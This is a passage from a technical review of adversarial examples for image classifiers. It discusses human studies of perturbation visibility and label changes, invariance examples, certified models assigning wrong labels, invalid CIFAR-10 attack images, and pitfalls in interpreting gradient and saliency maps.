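People can be very good at noticing a perturbation without seeing another class in it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. After seeing examples of faint and strong perturbations, each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

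Participants nearly always missed the faintest perturbations. Most answers were correct from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% were correct at 8/255. In Veerabadran and colleagues' study, participants seldom misclassified photographs perturbed with twice that budget. The two studies used different photographs and attacks, but together they strongly suggest that people can see perturbations much smaller than those that change what they call the object.

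The detection rates probably do not apply to everyday viewing. Participants knew what to look for and saw each photograph several times, so they may have compared a perturbed version with an earlier, cleaner one. A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who calls every image perturbed will detect every perturbation. Redgrave and Czajka included unaltered photographs to measure false alarms.

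Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to spot to count as truly successful attacks. This concern is reasonable if an attacker needs to avoid attention, but a perturbation's visibility is irrelevant to whether the image still shows the same bird.

### Small perturbations that changed people's answers

The perturbations in the experiments above came mainly from standard networks. Robust models produce more recognisable perturbations, which might affect people more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), using only perturbations small enough that researchers had presumed people's answers would be stable.

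Gaziv and colleagues tested whether a perturbation could stop people from reporting the original class, and whether it could make them report a particular new class. Perturbations from the robust models did both, and they describe the effects as strong. In summarising the experiment, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* that perturbations from standard networks had no such influence on people.

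This result differs in kind from a 52% preference between two omelettes because people changed the category they reported. It also undermines the idea that any perturbation below a certain size must preserve an image's class. People may ignore a change of a given size in most directions but respond strongly to one of the same size in a direction that a robust model finds.

A perturbation that is small by this standard can still exceed the budgets used to train and rank robust models, so these results do not show that perturbations within those budgets change people's answers.

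### Images on the boundary between two classes

Wei and colleagues instead generated new images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. They steered it towards images for which one classifier gave two digits equal probability, or images that two classifiers labelled differently, for example one as "3" and the other as "7". To help keep the images legible, they also used a model trained on people's judgements of what counts as a digit.

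In the main experiment, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, choosing freely among all ten digits. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. We can therefore partly predict which digits people will see from the classifiers' boundaries.

The results are weaker evidence about whether people find an image ambiguous. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. But each image had only about six answers, so an image could succeed when five people said "3" and one said "7". For about half of the images, people were nearly unanimous.

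Success also depended on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The first group includes digits that are easily confused in ordinary handwriting, and an average over all pairs hides how much success varied.

Before Wei and colleagues trained one of the classifiers on people's answers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08. Training raised it to 0.74. The low initial correlation may partly reflect the researchers' choice of images, which were limited to those that made the classifiers either very undecided or very confident. Even so, an image on a network's decision boundary is not necessarily one that people find ambiguous.

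Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural images from nine broad ImageNet classes. People disagreed more often than they did about digits, particularly for pairs such as bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. This shows that natural images can also be ambiguous between two classes when the method can generate a new picture. Because the experiment set no limit on the size of the perturbation, it does not show that a small one can make an existing photograph ambiguous.

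### When robust models disagree

If robust models classified images as people do, they could replace human labellers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet models on images designed to make the models disagree. All four were adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

For each image, the researchers chose two models and assigned each a class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each model gave its assigned class a high probability. The search minimised −log p − log q, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for their assigned classes. This sum is close to zero only when both probabilities are close to 1. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination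 gave 1,008 images.

Sixty people chose between the two classes without a time limit, with ten people judging each image. On the images designed for it, each model matched a person's answer between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time, so people clearly saw something in these images and largely agreed on what it was.

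Selecting images on which the models disagreed partly guarantees that the models score near 50%. The two models always gave opposite answers on their shared images, and people had to choose one of the two, so every human answer matched exactly one model. The two models' scores on those images must therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four models must be 50%, whatever people see. The actual scores were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%.

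The result is still informative, because one model could have done much better than the rest. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a model with human-like judgements would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, and the other models would have scored well below 50% on the images they shared with it. None of the four models stood out in this way.

Models that the search did not target give a fairer estimate of how far robust models differ from people. The same four models scored between 64.6% and 72.0% on images designed for other pairs. Another 17 robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The design does not force this gap of 14 percentage points, but the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because every image here was one on which two good robust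 models disagreed. Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced this kind of test in *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a preprint of a study published in 2020. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and changed the pixels directly by following gradients. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. When two robust models disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where one class ends and another begins. The newer study largely solved this problem by using an image generator.

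The two studies are compatible, because robust models can be closer to human judgement than standard models and still differ from it considerably. Adversarial training only controls a model's answers near the training images, and Reznik and colleagues did not restrict their images to that range. Golan and colleagues found that classifiers which model what each class looks like, as ABS does, predicted people's answers on digits and small photographs better than the other classifiers they tested. Nobody has yet shown the same for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

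### A test of whether the class has changed

A fairly small experiment can estimate how often perturbations of a given size change the label people give an image, for example for one robust CIFAR-10 model and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

1. Draw 100 test images at random before running any attack, and keep all of them, including those that give dull results.
2. Make three versions of each image: clean, with a worst-case perturbation, and with a random perturbation of the same norm. Shuffling the values of the worst-case perturbation gives a suitable random one. Clip both to the valid range, and then check that their sizes still match.
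3. Save the images as ordinary 8-bit files, and record the model's answer for each saved file.
4. Recruit 30 people and show each person only one version of each image, so that nobody can remember the clean one. Rotate the versions so that ten people see each. This gives 3,000 answers in total.
5. Ask "What does this picture show?" and offer all ten classes and "none of these". Set no time limit, and do not mention computers or perturbations.
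6. Take the class that more than half of the ten people choose as the majority label. Count a change only if the clean and perturbed versions both have a majority label and the two differ. Report images without a majority, or with a majority for "none", separately.

The last rule separates unreadable images from images that have become something else. The experimenters could also use a stricter threshold, such as the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues required, but they should choose it before seeing any answers.

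Suppose the worst-case perturbation changes the majority label of 12 images and the random one changes two, including one of those 12. Then 11 labels change only under the worst-case perturbation and one changes only under the random one. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. If each perturbation had changed 12 labels, we could only conclude that noise of this size makes some photographs hard to recognise.

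The model's recorded answers show which of the 12 are invariance examples, where the model has kept its original answer.

People whose labels do not change may still have noticed a faint resemblance. To measure this, the experimenters can add a second task in which participants choose between two versions of an image, as in Veerabadran and colleagues' study. This task has to come last because it reveals that the images are perturbed, and its results should not be added to the 12.

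The 100 images are only a sample, so the true rate of change could be higher or lower than 12%. With p = 0.12, n = 100 and z = 1.96, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the 95% range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 7% to 20%. With 400 images and the same rate, it would be about 9% to 16%. If no labels changed in a sample of 100, the upper limit would still be 3.7%, so a gallery of 100 photographs with unchanged labels could not rule out that the perturbation changes the label of one image in thirty. The interval applies only to this model, attack and budget, and it does not include the uncertainty from having just ten people judge each version.

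## Small perturbations that do change the class

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) measured how often a limited perturbation changes the label people give a digit, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) did the same for small photographs. Both found that this happens often enough to distort measurements of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also explained why choosing a different limit on the perturbation's size does not solve the problem.

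### Why no budget is the right size

A good classifier ignores changes that leave the human label alone and responds to changes that alter it. Training with a single perturbation budget can teach this only if, under the chosen norm, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with another label. The usual norms don't meet this condition. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird, a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the image recognisable as a goldfinch. They call this noise imperceptible, which may be an overstatement, since it amounts to about 0.05 per pixel value on a 224×224 image.

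To derive the trade-off, let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people assign to x, and let x₂ be the resulting image. If the norm does not match human judgments of similarity around x, there is an image x₁ that has the same label as x but is further from x than x₂ is.

- If the budget is smaller than ε*, x₁ lies outside it. Training does not constrain the model's answer there, so a harmless change may still fool the model.
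- If the budget is ε* or larger, x₂ lies inside it. Training then requires the model to give x₂ the label of x, and a model that complies has an invariance example.

The 20-pixel change that turned a 3 into a 5 has an L2 length of at most 4.5. Shifting a typical digit sideways until half of its ink misses its old position produces a change of length about 9.4. Any L2 budget large enough to allow this shift, which leaves the digit the same, would therefore also allow the change from 3 to 5. The smallest change that alters the class also differs from image to image, so one budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some images and too small for others.

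This argument does not rule out a classifier that agrees with people everywhere, but once the budget reaches ε*, the training objective counts that classifier's correct answer for x₂ as a failure. A better measure of distance would remove the conflict. But as noted earlier, finding one is at least as hard as classifying the images perfectly. It is also no harder, because a perfect classifier gives a suitable distance: 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others.

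### Features that are too robust

Even if training with a large budget requires wrong answers, it hardly lowers a model's ordinary accuracy on MNIST, because images like x₂ are missing from the data. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so images of two different digits almost always differ by nearly 1 at some pixel. The regions within an L∞ distance of 0.4 of each image therefore do not overlap, and a model can give all the required answers. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an endless supply of such centred, straightened digits might never include their altered images.

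That explains how a model can fit its training images, but the same models also do well on new digits. Some features must therefore predict the class in the dataset and survive large perturbations, yet differ from what people look at. Tramèr and colleagues describe these overly robust features with a simple mathematical model, adapted from one by Tsipras and colleagues.

Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first feature is half the class value, so 0.5 or −0.5, and people judge the class by this feature alone. The second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability (1 + 1/k)/2. In the real world k might be 100, so the second feature matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble a dataset tidy it, for instance by leaving out odd examples, and this strengthens accidental correlations. If tidying lowers k to 1.1, the second feature matches the class 95.5%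 of the time.

A classifier that uses only the second feature then has 95.5% accuracy on the dataset, and it looks extremely robust because no L∞ perturbation of up to 0.99 can change any of its answers. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 reverses the first feature, and with it the true class. An attacker can make this change wherever the classifier is right and leave the other examples alone, so that the classifier disagrees with people every time. The examples also have many weak features, which make a classifier trained only for accuracy fragile, as in the original model, so the same data can produce both kinds of failure.

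Tramèr and colleagues give the real example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number presumably doesn't help much in predicting whether a digit is an 8 in handwriting generally, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST. An L∞ perturbation of 0.4 can't push a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the 0.5 threshold.

### Turning digits into other digits

To find out how small a class-changing perturbation can be, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the nearest image of another class. For L0, the procedure was:

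1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make altered copies of these images by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, shearing them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. These changes should not affect which digit people see.
3. Choose the copy that is closest to the 8. In their example, it is a 3.
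4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use a generative model of digits to score how plausible each candidate is as a member of the new class, and keep a plausible one with few changes.

The last three steps remove differences that do not matter, such as a slightly longer tail at the bottom of the 3. These steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in an average of 25.9 pixels.

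The L∞ version is simpler because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the others can change. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target digit that tends to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1. They aligned the target with the original, then shifted the value of every pixel in the original towards the target's as far as the budget allowed.

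Both versions try to reach ε* without using the classifier under test, so the changes they make are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. A class change may exist within the budget even when an attempt fails to find one, so one of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers were the same new digit.

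| Budget | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the 100 unaltered digits received a new label. The 88% figure comes from only 50 digits, but its 95% confidence interval is still about 76% to 94%.

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense given the brightness of the strokes. With a budget of 0.3, the old strokes remain more than twice as bright as any new ones, at 0.7 against 0.3. With a budget of 0.4, the old strokes can be dimmed to 0.6 and new ones can reach 0.4. Careful editing can then change the class, whereas at 0.3 it barely improved on the automated method.

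The study has some weaknesses. Each altered digit received fewer than six answers on average, because the 40 people gave 2,000 answers about at least 350 of them. For L0, the paper reports 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 digits, so at least one count must be wrong. The study also had no random perturbation as a control. This matters less than in most studies, because noise might make a digit unreadable but would seldom lead people to agree on a particular new digit.

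### How robust models classify the new digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the successfully altered digits. The table shows each model's accuracy under an ordinary attack, scored against the original labels, and how often it gave the altered digits the new label that people had chosen. ABS is Schott and colleagues' classifier that draws digits.

| Model | Accuracy under attack, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement with new labels, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement with new labels, 0.4 |
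|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two models most resistant to ordinary L∞ attacks agreed with people least often. On digits altered within a budget of 0.3, they never gave the new label that people gave. For L0 changes, the standard network gave the new label for 80% of the digits, and the robust models did so for 27% to 58%.

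The network trained against L2 perturbations is an exception to this pattern, since it had almost no L∞ robustness but still gave the new label only 5% of the time. The percentages also come from few images. At 0.3, people relabelled only about 21 of the automated digits, so 5% is one image.

A series of networks trained with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 gave a clearer result, because only the budget varied. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than a standard one. The proof does not predict this, since such small budgets should rarely include a class change, so adversarial training seems to make networks ignore more than its objective requires. This insensitivity to real changes extended further beyond the training budget than the protection against ordinary attacks did. A network trained at 0.2 classified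 only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but it was still less likely than a standard network to detect a real class change of that size.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to counter this by rotating and shifting the training digits before perturbing them, which makes accidental features less useful. Networks became harder to train with large perturbation budgets, as expected if perturbations that large can change the true class. The new networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

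### A certificate for the wrong label

Ordinary robustness tests show only that certain attacks failed. A certified model comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a set size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues published such a model for MNIST in 2019. For 87% of the test digits, no L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 can change the model's correct answer.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 automated digits with a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% of the digits. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%, but 63% fits the other results better. People relabelled 37 of the 100 automated digits, so a model that always gave the original label would agree with them on the other 63. Likewise, 88% of the handmade digits have new labels, which leaves 12%. Tramèr and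 colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance, but the model got this score by consistently giving the original label, not by guessing.

The certificate is still mathematically correct, because it concerns only the model's output. For a certified digit x with label y, it guarantees that the model outputs y for every image within 0.4 of x. The proof neither assumes nor shows that y is the right label for all those images.

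Where that assumption fails, the certificate guarantees an error. If someone turns a certified 3 into a 5 within the budget, the model will still classify it as a 3. People relabelled 88% of the handmade digits. If 87% of the handmade digits came from certified originals, at least 75% would be both certified and relabelled, and the model would be provably wrong on all of those.

### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

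Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only dataset on which researchers could train models to withstand large perturbations. They expected photographs to show the same trade-off once models became robust enough, and cited some early evidence. Sharif and colleagues reported in 2018 that L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Co and colleagues showed the same year that perturbations of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Both sizes are well above the usual budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

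Bartoldson and colleagues found class changes within the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Their best model classified 93.68% of unperturbed test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. It failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled these attacked images, choosing among the ten classes and rating their confidence as low or high. The people then labelled the clean versions.

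An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. Among the invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning most raters and the model gave the same wrong label. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues show an image labelled "horse" that the model classified as a dog. The other invalid images were "ambiguous", with no clear object of any class.

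The study produced several figures that are easy to confuse:

| | Images | Share of the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong under attack | 2,629 | 26.3% |
| The average person is wrong | about 954 | 9.5% |
| Invalid | 727 | 7.3% |
| Deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from the second row. Only the deceptive images clearly turned into something else, and for these the benchmark counts the model's answer as wrong even though most of the people gave the same answer. The test by Reznik and colleagues showed that such agreement does not mean robust models generally classify images as people do.

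Excluding the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the model classified 7,371 correctly. Its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

All three human raters belonged to the research team, so they knew the purpose of the study and that the images came from attacks. They could not answer "none of these". Lucky guesses could also make an image count as valid, since four raters guessing at random would give it at least two correct labels about 5% of the time. GPT-4, the fourth rater, got only 44% of its labels correct. A better rater might have made some of the 727 invalid images count as valid, because a wrong label doesn't count against an image. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of human raters and have put some of the images in a public quiz.

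Judging by the model's ordinary accuracy, it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images even without a perturbation. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. Some of the invalid images may therefore have been unclear from the start. A stricter test would count only images that the raters could identify when clean, and would compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

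Nobody showed the other 7,371 images to people. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label them all correctly, so they call the resulting average human accuracy, 90.46%, an upper bound. The assumption also hides the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found on digits. If a perturbation turned a cat into a dog for people while the model still answered "cat", the image would be among the 7,371 and would count as a success.

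The corrected score of 79.49% probably overestimates how often the model withstands harmless perturbations. Every image removed from the benchmark was one that the model had failed on, so the removals could only raise the score. AutoAttack also stops working on an image once it finds a perturbation that fools the model. If that perturbation makes the photograph invalid, there may still be another within the same budget that fools the model and leaves the object clear. Researchers could improve the estimate by repeating the attack from different starting points and excluding an image only if every successful perturbation is invalid.

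Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated how robustness grows with model size and training data. Their curves level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people, and they take the match as a sign that invalid images set the limit. The match is suggestive, but the human estimate comes from attacks on one model. Attacks on a more robust model might well have to change the images more, which would lower the human estimate.

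The trade-off can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the image labelled "horse" with ten steps of projected gradient descent, an attack of the kind used in training. People might see either a horse or a dog in the result, but adversarial training would still train the model to answer "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Results since 2024

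The CIFAR-10 record has moved only slightly since then. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the same model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining it. It adds a step before each activation function that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. This stops small deviations, which an attacker could exploit, from reaching the next layer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists this model as the most robust at that budget among 98 published between 2018 and 2024. The model classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, 5.9 percentage points below the best standard model.

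Attacks still defeat the improved model on 24.7% of the images, and it is unclear how many of those are invalid. The figure of 727 cannot be assumed to apply to this model, because the perturbations depend on the model under attack. No larger relabelling of attacked CIFAR-10 images seems to have followed. Redgrave and Czajka ran a larger study, but it tested only whether people noticed perturbations.

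Some anecdotal evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a defence he had helped design, which combines predictions from many layers of a network and from the image at several resolutions. With a budget of 8/255, one perturbation changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed these two images at a lecture, most of the audience chose the model's new answers. But the audience picked from a short list of classes, which can produce agreement by itself, and two selected images cannot show how often this happens.

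The same note shows how a large perturbation can be mistaken for a small one. Another group had reported breaking the defence almost completely with an attack that ran for up to 20 rounds, each treating the previous round's perturbed image as the new original. Every round stayed within 8/255, but the total reached about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three and as much as 160/255 by the end. The group confirmed the mistake. Anyone who finds that a small perturbation has changed an image's class should measure the final image against the untouched original.

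### Large changes that the model ignores

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make people see a different class. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji asks how much of an image an attacker can destroy without changing the model's answer. The method reverses both parts of projected gradient descent. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it, and the projection pushes the image further from the original if the perturbation is shorter than a chosen L2 length. The method keeps only images that the model still classifies correctly, so the model's accuracy on them is 100% by construction. Its confidence also stayed close to 100%.

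Five people labelled the resulting CIFAR-10 images and could answer "cannot tell". The control was random noise of the same L2 length.

| Minimum L2 length | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, perturbed images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

These perturbations are large. A length of 16 is about half the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image, and more than the length of what remains of the image after subtracting the average colour. At that length, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Most of the images had become unreadable instead of changing class, so they are not invariance examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense.

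The pilot is very small, with 12 to 23 answers for each perturbation length, and it gives no clear evidence that the perturbation's direction mattered to people, since random noise affected them about as much. The direction did affect a second network that was not used in the attack. At length 16, this network gave the correct label for 48.5% of the perturbed images, compared with 14.5% of the noisy ones. The perturbations must therefore have kept or added something that the second network associated with the class, even though people could seldom name the object.

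Digits and photographs differed here too. Perturbations on MNIST reached a length of about 11, more than that of a typical digit image, but a second network still classified 94% of the digits correctly. On ImageNet photographs, a second network's accuracy was only about 10% at a length of about 61 and fell to zero with larger perturbations. Borji concludes that perturbations that preserve a digit network's classification also preserve the structure that defines the digit, while those on photographs rely on patterns specific to one network. This fits the earlier evidence about perturbations that change the classification, though Borji did not test the digits on people.

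Adversarial training did not help. A CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks kept its original prediction on the heavily perturbed images as reliably as a standard network. Borji concludes that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, but the experiment could not have shown whether adversarial training makes this problem worse, as Tramèr and colleagues found for digits, because the attack already succeeded every time on the standard network. A better comparison would be to count how many of each network's perturbed images people can still name when the perturbations have the same L2 length.

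## Mistakes in reading meaning into gradient images

A picture of an input gradient or a perturbation can mislead even when it was calculated correctly. Some errors come from how researchers choose and display the pictures, and others from confusing what a model responds to with what it normally uses. Many of the checks for these errors come from research on saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a model's answer. The plain input gradient is the simplest saliency map, so this research applies directly to it, and slightly less directly to perturbations that an attack builds up over many steps.

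### Enlarging until a shape appears

A researcher who tries ten magnifications of a perturbation and keeps the one that shows a 7 has chosen the result. Readers should suspect this when a figure gives no multiplier or uses a different one for each picture. The mistake is worse if the researcher adds the enlarged perturbation back to the image, as Lyu and colleagues did with their digits.

Software that automatically stretches every picture to full contrast can cause the same problem without the user noticing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of the loss is close to zero when a model is very confident, so random effects of training can easily dominate it. An image of such a gradient at full contrast may show little besides those random effects.

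A multiplier fixed in advance and a random control drawn in the same way guard against both problems.

### Choosing striking examples

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested saliency maps on 565 ImageNet photographs in which the object's outline was known. For a vision transformer, the strongest point of the plain gradient fell on the object in 36.1% of them, or about 204 photographs. A gallery of only those photographs would make the gradient look reliable, even though its strongest point missed the object in nearly two-thirds of the full set.

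A gallery is suspect if the researcher does not report how many images they looked at. Researchers can address this by drawing the images at random before computing anything and reporting the count. They can also start from an interesting case and then check whether it is typical. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies weather-forecasting networks, did this with a forecast of Hurricane Laura, repeating the analysis on 50 random predictions and on the 50 with the largest errors, and found similar results.

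A large number of examples can exaggerate the evidence if many are nearly the same. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested saliency maps on 368 edited photographs that came from 217 scenes. They therefore treated each scene, rather than each photograph, as the independent unit when calculating uncertainty.

### Crediting the perturbation with the object's outline

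A picture of a perturbation may show a clear bird because the original photograph does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined several ways this happens.

The most obvious mistake is to multiply the gradient by the image, as some popular saliency methods do. The background of an MNIST digit is 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and the result looks like the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

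The product also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites work by Kindermans and colleagues showing that some saliency maps change if we add a constant to every pixel and adjust the network so that its output stays the same. For example, if we store white ink as 0 and the black background as −1, the gradient stays the same, but the product is now zero on the ink and shows the background.

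Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient is constant within a uniform patch, where the filter's results are all positive or all negative, and changes near an edge, where some are positive and others negative.

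An edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, is a good comparison because it involves no model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps, and warned that viewers may mistake the edges for an explanation of the model's answer because they belong to the right object. If the outline in a perturbation is no clearer or more selective than the one an edge detector draws, we learn nothing about the model from it.

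### Comparing with randomised weights

A stricter check is to draw the same picture for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they redrew the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network has learned.

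The plain gradient passed the test because it changed as the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, but it failed because those pictures stayed the same however many weights were random.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The map had therefore changed completely, although it looked much the same.

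A second version of the check used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks could not learn how images relate to their true classes. The plain gradients again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

We can apply the same idea to perturbations by running the attack on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same image, budget and display. Any outline that appears in the pictures from both networks probably comes from the image or the network's architecture.

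Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained and an untrained network could both highlight it, and the trained network's map would be correct. They built tasks in which the right answer was more specific. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check as easily as the plain gradient did.

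This is a good reason not to reject a method because it fails on centred digits. It also makes passing a weak requirement, since two methods that produce quite different images can both pass.

Tests from 2026 broadly agree. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that plain gradients depend on the weights in both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but that this does not make them faithful. It also found that two maps can look alike even when the calculations behind them clearly differ. Similar maps therefore do not prove that a method ignores the weights, because the difference may not be visible.

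Results for other methods are less consistent. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and its maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomised parts of a network and compared the new SmoothGrad maps for 40 images with the originals. The correlation was 0.75 after randomising the final classifier and 0.81 after also randomising the last feature block. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of another network, and the difference between its new methods and older ones depended on the measure of similarity.

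A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two untrained networks' maps are. *GNN-VIEW* makes this comparison by randomising the weights five times. The untrained networks' maps resembled each other more than any of them resembled the trained network's map, which is good evidence that training affected the map.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image can also mislead. If the gradient at a pixel is +1 for one copy and −1 for another, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model. A bright area in the absolute average therefore does not show which way to change the image.

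### Judging from one model or training run

Drawing many images from the same network does not show whether a result holds for other networks. In the tests on 565 photographs, the strongest point of the plain gradient fell on the object 73.8% of the time for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 36.1% of the time for the vision transformer. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could easily praise or dismiss gradients in general.

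Kuturin and colleagues found an even larger difference between two versions of a detector for AI-generated images. They tested whether deleting the region highlighted by a saliency map lowered the detector's score more than deleting a random region. One version called 96 of 100 edited photographs genuine, and no map did measurably better than a random one. For the other version, 12 of 17 maps did better than random on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated images. They conclude that a ranking of saliency methods applies only to the detector it was measured on.

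*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also treats the look of gradient maps as a result of both the training procedure and the method that draws them. The earlier results on weight decay and adversarial training are consistent with this. To check whether a pattern is specific to one network, a researcher can train the same architecture several times from different random starting points, repeat the attack on each network, and then try at least one other architecture. A pattern that appears in only one network may still be real, but it is evidence only about that network.

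### Pictures made from raw scores

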